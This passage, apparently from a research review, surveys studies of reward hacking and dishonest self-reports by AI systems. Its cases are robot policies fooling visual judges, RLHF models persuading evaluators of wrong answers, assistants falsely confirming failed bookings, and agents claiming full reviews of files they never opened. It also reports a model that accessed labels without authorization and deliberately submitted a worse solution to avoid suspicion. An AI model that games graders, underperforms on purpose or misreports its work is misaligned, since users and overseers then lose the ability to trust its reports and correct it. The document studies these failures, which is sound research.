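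Every policy received images from both cameras and the position of the arm, so a policy trained with GPT-5 as its judge could use wrist images that GPT-5 never received. The headline comparison of 24 tasks with 7 and 5 is between different judges that also had different views.

Schroeder and colleagues chose the external view because, on ten simple Meta-World tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini trained better policies with the external camera alone than with the wrist camera or both together. When given combined images from the real robots, the models sometimes reported several robots in the scene. So it would be wrong to assume that the missing wrist view explains the models' poor results. But the test measured only success rates, so it does not show whether the extra view reduced hacking.

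Schroeder and colleagues also instructed the two models differently, telling Gemini to avoid overestimating progress when unsure but giving GPT-5 no such warning. Despite the warning, most of Gemini's failures were reward hacking.

### A small error rate that misled training

Gumbsch and colleagues begin their paper on improving judges' instructions with an experiment in which a simulated arm must place a nut on a peg. An unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B scored every step as 1 or 0, and the arm's policy trained on those scores. Over five runs the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task.

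The judge's results on successful demonstrations suggest why. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three demonstrations into clips that ended at successive steps and ran the judge on each one. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet in place and only 0.6% of those in which it was, so an unfinished task was roughly nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one.

The judge scored every step in this setup, which was deliberately made vulnerable so that false positives would have a visible effect. In the paper's main experiments, the judge gives one score at the end of each episode.

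The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction and leaves the judge unchanged. A second vision-language model suggests new wording based on the judge's mistakes, and the software keeps a suggestion if it scores better on the demonstration clips. In that score, avoiding false positives counts a hundred times as much as recognizing successes. On a task where the robot places a can in a container, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but recognition of real successes fell from 100% to 68.8%.

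This trade helped training. In simulation, success rates rose by up to 40%. On a real robot that puts a lid on a pot, policies did about 20% better after around 100 episodes than with the original instruction. A robot can evidently still learn a task from a judge that misses a third of successes, if the judge rarely rewards failures.

However, all the clips came from successful demonstrations, so the absence of false positives doesn't show that the judge will reject an unusual pose that a policy discovers later. Some of the new instructions are also odd. One for closing a box with its cover never mentions the cover, and instead has the judge check that the gripper has lifted the box and that a green dot is visible on top. Gumbsch and colleagues found that policies trained with different versions of the instructions reached similar success rates, and they suggest that such wording fits the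 way the judge represents the scene.

### When the reward ignores the image

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem outside robotics. They trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The model always received the image, while the researchers changed what the reward checked:

- **R1** checks whether the response is a refusal and compares that with a label marking the example as harmless, risky or ambiguous.
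- **R2** also compares the words in the response with a reference answer.
- **R3** adds a comparison with a list of things visible in the image, and penalizes words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then used the image and the reference answer to classify each response as reward hacking or not. Unnecessary refusals and generic answers both counted as hacking. The table gives the hacking rates on examples without ambiguous cases, by the trained model's parameter count.

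| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2: adds reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3: adds list of visible things | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The scoring rules explain much of the problem with R1. Refusing earns 3 points on a risky example and loses 1.5 on a harmless one, while answering loses 3 on a risky example and earns 1.5 on a harmless one. The training set had 234 risky and 415 harmless examples. Before small adjustments for length and repetition, refusing everything earned about 0.12 points per example, answering everything lost about 0.12, and telling the two kinds apart would have earned about 2.04. Blanket refusal was therefore an easy shortcut but far from the best strategy. R1 also gave any answer to a harmless question the same basic score, whether or not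 it was correct.

Adding ambiguous examples raised the smallest model's hacking rate under R1 to 48.1%. This increase is weak evidence about the effect of missing information, because the designers deliberately made R1 favor refusal, giving 2 points for refusing an ambiguous example and 0.5 for answering it. R2 both reverses that preference and adds the reference answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the extra information.

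R3 did slightly worse than R2 at every model size. Its word list rewards a response for naming objects in the image even if the response makes no real use of them. For the smallest model, the difference is only about seven of the 320 test examples, but the consistent direction suggests that a crude check can create a new shortcut.

Yao and colleagues also report that hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5% with a better check, in which a vision-language model judged whether answers matched the image. They present this as a change of verifier with everything else fixed, but this test used questions about charts rather than the safety questions. They also used the same model to supply the training reward and to measure hacking, so the trained model may have learned what that model scores highly.

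To show that training creates new failures, Yao and colleagues look at responses that score higher on the training reward than the starting model's response to the same question. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among responses overall. This measure doesn't show whether the starting model had already failed on the same question. Stronger evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which the smallest model's average quality fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale under R1.

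A policy with access to visual evidence may stop using it when the reward depends only on the answer. Xu (2026) found in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* that a model trained this way increasingly gave the same answers when a video's frames were shuffled.

### Occlusion or misreading?

Most of these experiments change the judge, its training or its instructions, but not its view of the episode. They show that policies can exploit a visual judge, but they rarely show whether the judge lacked evidence or misread the evidence it had.

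A model can misread an image even when nothing blocks the camera. Liu and colleagues tested a vision-language model on unobstructed images of a robot closing a faucet. The model recognized every success when the arm's position resembled the expert's, but only 20% of successes when the arm was elsewhere, although the faucet was closed in both cases. A policy trained on those judgments would earn reward more often for closing the faucet if it also imitated the expert's pose. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a related fault, in which rewording the instruction changes the reward for an identical robot trajectory.

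Gumbsch and colleagues did vary the view by changing how many frames the judge received. On two tasks, five frames led to better policies than either the final frame alone or the full video. The final frame may leave out useful evidence, but missing evidence can't explain why the full video did worse. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make judging harder for the model. As in the camera test for GPT-5 and Gemini, the reported results are success rates, which don't show how often policies faked success under each view.

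Simulators allow a more direct test. Researchers could save the episodes that fooled a judge, render them again from an angle where nothing hides the object, and have the same judge score them. If the judge still reported success, it would be misreading visible evidence. If it recognized the failures and still accepted real successes from the new angle, the original view probably caused the errors.

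## What do language models learn when evaluators judge only the answer?

Evaluators of language models often see only the answer and lack the time or means to check the passage, log or product data behind it. Researchers can still measure the truth separately, for example with an answer key or a record of failed tool calls. The first experiments of this kind date from 2024 and mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading models.

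### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired people to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five readers without a time limit had already determined which option was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

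The training rewards were based on much narrower views. For the reading questions, a reward model received the question, the options and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. Wen and colleagues tried a specialized reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated the evaluators, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

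The 35 people who judged the reading answers had the passage but only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it in full. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
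|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the specialized reward model, the evaluators' verdicts after RLHF were less accurate than random guessing. The evaluators were no less careful than before, spending the full three minutes on both versions' answers to the reading questions and slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540).

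The evaluators' written reasons help explain why they accepted wrong answers. Before RLHF, they could often spot the model's wrong answers because it cited irrelevant evidence, or defended one option at first and the other by the end. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one option and supported it with invented evidence or with real sentences picked selectively from the passage. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because statistics the model had made up seemed to support it.

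The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The students fell back on running tests, and many wrong programs passed. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

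As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. On the reading task, the models' explanations were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. These results suggest that the persuasive wrong answers came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

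### A dispute over missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the policy had barely seen the passages either, because the software cut each one to under 500 tokens. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. With so little information, a policy can do little except guess and then argue well. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

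They then repeated the training with the general reward model, making three changes: both the policy and the reward model received the full passage, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance.

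The original team replied that widely used training software commonly truncates text. They had deliberately left the passage out of the specialized reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They considered the flawed rewards part of the design, but said they had neither rewarded nor prompted deception of human evaluators.

That reply defends the restricted view of the reward model better than it defends the restricted view of the policy. Developers often have to work with overseers who can't check everything, but they rarely want to train a model on questions it can't answer. (In the control experiment correctness did rise, so some improvement was possible, at least if that run used the same shortened passages.)

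The rerun also leaves the effect of the overseer's view uncertain, because Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to the policy and the reward model at the same time. They report that reward hacking disappeared even without the full passages, but they define it as rising reward with falling accuracy. If reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was still getting higher scores without answering more accurately.

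The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, so that result is the stronger half of the original paper. The reading result mainly shows what a policy learns when neither it nor its reward model can check the source.

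### Bookings that never went through

In the next experiment, the policy had access to the truth. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an assistant to book flights, hotels, restaurants and events. Every booking attempt returned an error, such as a failed database connection. The assistant received the error message, but the user saw only the chat.

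A language model played the user and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the top sixteenth of the conversations served as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. This imitates a company that trains its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and rarely misbehaved in this task.

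Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. Within a few rounds it learned to avoid those ratings in three ways:

- It said that the booking had succeeded.
- It raised doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- It carried on as if it had never tried to book, and asked for more details.

The false confirmation is the clearest case of faking, because the user gives the rating a completed booking would get but has no ticket. The other two cases hide a failure without claiming a success, like the hidden CUDA error in Lang and colleagues' example.

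Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. Its input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions stated that the user could not see them. With this filter, the assistant no longer learned to claim success, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Several variants of the filter, including using a finer scale of harm and using rejected conversations as bad examples, gave mixed results.

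The filter had the evidence but often failed to classify the steering as deceptive. It also only removed examples, while the ratings still came from users who couldn't see the errors. Adding a second judge with a better view therefore changed which behavior the assistant learned but didn't remove the incentive to hide failures.

The task put honesty at an unusual disadvantage. The tool always failed, so the assistant could never earn a good rating with a real booking, and the error message included an instruction not to suggest booking again. The experiment shows what a model learns to report after a failure, but not whether it would fake a booking when a real one was possible. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that constant errors are unrealistic and that the experiment involved no real users. They found the same pattern of learned misbehavior in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion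 parameters.

Hidden tool calls can mislead any user. In a separate task, where the assistant played a therapist, only certain users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users made up only 2% of the simulated users, the model learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests would often have missed the change.

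### Claims about products the buyer cannot inspect

An assistant that knows a booking failed can report the failure, but sometimes an assistant has no information either way. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop in which the customer sees only the prices and asks the assistant about a feature, such as 5G support. The assistant sees a table of product details. The researchers varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left that entry out.

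The models came from the earlier *RLHS* project, which trained them for immediate user satisfaction and also tested feedback given after customers learned what they had bought. The table below gives the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8B said that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
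| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the experiment, so these figures imply that when the assistant told a customer a product had the feature, its own information supported the claim 73% of the time before RLHF and only 39% after. Real shops have a different mix of products, and an unsupported claim can be true by luck, but the assistant's claims clearly became much less reliable.

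Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased false assurances more when the assistant lacked information than when it knew the feature was absent. This is true of the increase in percentage points (64 versus 56) and in odds, but the rate grew about fourfold in the first case and nearly sixfold in the second, so the ranking depends on the measure. Both increases are large, and a lack of information can't explain the second.

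To see whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues compared what it told customers with its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts. They treated the probability that it gave to a statement in those questions as its belief, p, and recorded its claim to the customer as y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

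where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. (A model that always asserted the opposite of its belief would also score near 0, so one has to check the sign of r as well.) The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so it seems to have stopped reporting what it knew rather than forgotten it. A probability on a multiple-choice question is, however, only an indirect measure of what a model believes.

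After RLHF, customers who couldn't check the product gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. Paltering, Liang and colleagues' term for making literally true but misleading statements, also became much more common. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. After RLHF, paltering was associated with a larger loss to the customer than unsupported claims. Checking each statement against the product table would not catch paltering, because every statement can be accurate.

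The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false assurances. A language model labeled the responses for paltering. Its labels matched the majority human label in 70–90% of cases, but the people who labeled a sample agreed with one another only slightly. False assurances are easier to judge, since a labeler can check whether the assistant said, for example, that a phone supports 5G.

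### Newer models and their graders

More recent training often uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model trained this way increasingly claimed that its response met the rubric, even when it had left out the derivation or explanation that the task required. The judge could still give such responses high scores. These claims resemble the overclaiming that researchers have since measured in released agents, except that here the judge had the whole response and could have noticed what was missing.

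To measure how far these assertions raised the scores, the researchers had a judge regrade the suspect responses. The judge had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met, and could no longer credit a bare claim or an empty heading. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related habit, in which models pad their answers to satisfy completeness criteria without adding substance. Requiring quotations helps catch missing content, but a judge can still find text to quote in a padded answer.

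A model might do these things out of habit, because similar responses scored well in training, or because it has learned to work out what its grader will reward. The difference matters when the grader changes, since a habit may stop scoring well, while a model that works out what the new grader will reward can adapt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for the second possibility in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

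The researchers changed the model's beliefs about its grader by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In these documents, the grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The two had to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences and never how AI models responded to them, so the model had no behavior to copy.

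For a behavior f, such as using double quotation marks in code, the researchers compared the two copies by

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other authority opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes f, other authority wants it)

where R is how often the model does f, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using logits keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

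In the most striking test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The formula gives a gap of about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

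The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading about a grader that rewards finished tasks. It may already have been acting as though finishing the task was what counted. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it far more honest. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent.

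Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless questions of style, the model also sided with the grader more often, on average, as training went on. Its choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little or not at all. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The grader in these tests existed only in the documents, so no evaluator had a restricted view. The tests add to the earlier experiments with evidence that a model can break a commitment to get what it believes is a better score. If such a model believed that its grader read only the answer, it would presumably favor answers that looked right. The evidence comes from coding tasks and checkpoints without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out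 that some feature of the documents favored one authority over the other.

Newer models show signs of similar behavior. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In another Anthropic case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator who saw only the submission would have taken it for honest, imperfect work.

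## How far do agents' final reports depart from what they did?

Many users read little of an agent's work beyond its final report, but researchers can compare that report with the transcript. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a team led by Tara Research built OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks, and ran twelve models on it.

### Five reviews that an agent could finish

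In each task, the agent received a folder of files in which the researchers had planted defects. It had to write a one-page brief, including a note on how it had scoped its review.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure setup | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm cannot trigger its response |
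| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning from a software backlog | 519 | 3 | A failing backup job reports success |

No tool was broken and no file was missing. Every commercial model tested had a context window large enough to take in all of a task's files at once. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

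A program counted a file as touched by the agent if at least one line found in no other file appeared in a tool's output, either to the agent or to one of its subagents (helper agents to which it delegates work). A single search hit was enough, but a file name in a directory listing was not.

This definition is very lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines, and the researchers still counted that review as complete. The results below therefore miss some false claims of a full reading.

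### How often agents hid the gap

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). That isn't dishonest in itself, since a targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large folder. But in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent told the user it had done a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

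The last three columns of the table show percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
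| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

Counting only explicit falsehoods would overstate Grok-4.6's honesty. It made far fewer of them than any other model, but its reports usually left out the gaps in its work. It disclosed those gaps no more often than Fable 5, which made false claims in nearly three-quarters of its incomplete runs.

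Some final reports claimed far more work than the agent had done. In one proof review, Sonnet 5 opened a single file and wrote that it had read all 240 files in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

These rates are for long, tedious reviews, not agent work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior.

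### The judge behind the labels

Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the 774 incomplete runs into the three categories. It received the agent's final message, any saved report that the message didn't reproduce, and the computed list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript.

The researchers tested the judge's consistency by having it label every run eight times. It gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of the runs, and most of its disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a full review or had only failed to mention that its review was incomplete. Resampling the labels moved the overall misleading rate by less than one percentage point. This consistency doesn't show that the labels are correct, and some are debatable. Gemini wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against meeting minutes after opening 21 of them. The judge labeled this as an undisclosed gap,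 although a stricter reader could call it a false claim. The researchers published no example for three combinations of task and label, because no run was clear enough for a reader to agree with the label on sight.

### What the users would have missed

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. The false claim itself did not make those reviews worse, since agents missed 57.5% across all incomplete runs, including the honest ones. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where errors are hard to spot.

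Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. A false claim to have read everything is harmful because a user who believes it has no reason to check the remaining files.

### Requiring agents to delegate

Agents might leave files unread because the job is too long for one worker. To test this, the researchers did another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

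| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among them | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Admissions among them | 66 | 12 |

The researchers conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Users still benefit, because misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews. But when a gap in coverage remained, the agent hardly ever mentioned it.

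One possible reason is that the main agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes the system card for Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In such a case, the main agent may pass on a false statement without any particular evidence that it is false.

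### Claims compared with results

Other researchers compare what the agent said with the outcome of the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a program checks the final database. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% (about 6% of all runs) ended with the agent announcing success, for example by confirming a refund. The share of failed runs that ended this way varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

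The rate of false successes also varied by setting. It was 45–48% of failures for airline and retail customers but only 3% for telecom customers, where the simulated user can check the state independently. This is consistent with agents making fewer false claims to people who can check them. Advani treats that only as a hypothesis, because the telecom setting was the only one of its kind, had just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in many ways.

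In AppWorld, a set of tasks using simulated personal apps, agents record their own success or failure in a database. Advani left out runs that recorded nothing and agent designs that always record success. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, which used older models such as GPT-4o.

A false success in this sense can be an honest mistake. For tau2-bench, Advani's software searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "successfully", so an agent that refunded the wrong amount could get the same label as one that never issued a refund. OverclaimBench avoids this problem because its tool records show whether the agent opened a file.

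Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the mismatch without reference to intent. They give an episode two yes-or-no scores: φ_exec is 1 if the agent's recorded actions support the conclusion that it completed the task as required, and φ_report is 1 if its final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

φ_exec < φ_report

An agent that cannot open a required file and uses another source meets this definition if it hides the substitution, but not if it discloses it. Xu and colleagues labeled as unfaithful 940 of 3,210 episodes (29%) from three small open models. They deliberately obstructed many of the tasks and then collected extra episodes to balance the two classes, so the 29% is not a natural rate.

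They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to estimate, during a run, the risk of an unfaithful report. When the risk was high, the software prompted the agent to review its record and correct unsupported claims. This reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average, so agents could often give a more accurate account when prompted to check their records.

### Reports from real use

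Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for the same problem in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software repositories. They used a language model to find and label 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, typically by saying that a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded when it hadn't. That is about 3,640 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions.

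The true number could be much higher, because Tang and colleagues counted only what developers noticed and complained about. Developers will object when they click a button and nothing happens, but probably not when an agent falsely says it read every file. On the other hand, the count includes cases where an agent reasonably expected a fix to work and was wrong.

Misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so misreporting did not necessarily become more frequent. The increase in share is also not statistically significant within either of the two main settings, code editors and command-line tools.

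In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed actions it had never taken. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports similar behavior from a review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. In the reviewed sessions, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

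### Developers' own measurements

In another test from the same system card, which had much more encouraging results, Anthropic asked models to summarize a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026).

Fable 5 did well here even though it misled users in about 75% of its incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Failed tests may be easier to report because they leave an error message in the record that the model only has to repeat, while an unopened file leaves nothing, so the agent has to notice the absence. Anthropic may also have trained its models on situations like failed tests. Either way, a low rate of misleading reports on one kind of honesty test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

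Comparable figures for the newest models are scarce. The OverclaimBench results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still lists stopping early and final reports among the behaviors that may need special instructions. This suggests that the problem persists, but the guide gives no rate. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That finding concerns cases where the model is instructed to assert something false, and OverclaimBench does not use such instructions.

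Such measurements are harder to interpret when models recognize that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, the published rates of inaccurate reports are too low.

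### Why do agents overclaim?

Training may have rewarded convincing reports. A grader who reads only the final message may give a lower score to an agent that admits skipping half the files than to one that says it read everything. This is deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' sense, and here the agent itself writes what the overseer sees. OpenAI has given this kind of explanation for o3, blaming graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* had earlier suggested that training may have rewarded fake tool calls as if they were real. OpenAI's account is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations because the company knows how it trained the model, but the account covers only one case.

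OpenAI responded by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. OpenAI's explanation could be right even so, because honesty learned from admitting failure on impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious ones, where the agent can stop without having failed at anything.

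The false reports may also have arisen without any mistakes by graders. If every training task was short enough for the agent to finish easily, an agent that had learned to report what it did would earn the same reward as one that had learned to end every task by announcing completion. The two would behave differently only later, on a job with 519 files. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. If this is the cause, showing graders the full transcript would not have helped, because the training runs contained no false reports to catch. Developers would first need to add tasks long enough that agents might skip some of the work.

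METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. This fits both explanations, since a false claim saves more work when there is more work to do. Advani's AppWorld results show the opposite pattern: agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. These percentages cover only failed tasks, however, and an agent that fails an easy task may be especially likely not to have noticed the failure.

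The third possible explanation is plain error. OverclaimBench gave a model a single flawed proof to check, and in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, then certified that it had checked every line. It seems to have recognized a familiar argument and described the version it expected. Xu and colleagues' success with reminders also fits a failure to check, although the agent might equally take a reminder as a sign that honesty is now the priority.

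Simple forgetfulness can't easily explain a claim to have read 240 files after opening one. If agents were losing count, false claims should be more common when the gap is small, and they weren't. It would help to know whether agents also err in the other direction, by saying they skipped files they had read, but none of these measurements can show that. OverclaimBench automatically labels a run complete if the agent touched every file, Advani counts false claims only among failures, and Xu and colleagues exclude reports that understate what the agent did.

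Even if agents' reports consistently erred toward overclaiming, that would not prove that reward caused it. Language models learn from human writing, and people who write reviews have usually read the material. A model could therefore naturally write "I read all the files" in a review even if no grader had ever rewarded it.

Data from released models can't separate these explanations, because each predicts the same confident report over the same incomplete transcript. Outsiders generally don't know what the graders saw during training or how long the training tasks were. Comparing Opus 5 with GPT-5.6-luna doesn't solve this, because they differ in training data, graders and software. To isolate the effect of the overseer's view, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same long tasks and change only whether the grader can read the transcript.

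## Can one predict which behaviors will be faked?

Outsiders can't check which rewards shaped a released agent. But researchers working with a robot policy in a simulator can score its existing behaviors before training it, and those scores predict fairly well which failures will become more common. Luo and colleagues showed this in *CriticHack*, their study of the robot that opened the wrong drawer, using a rule that follows from a common form of reinforcement learning.

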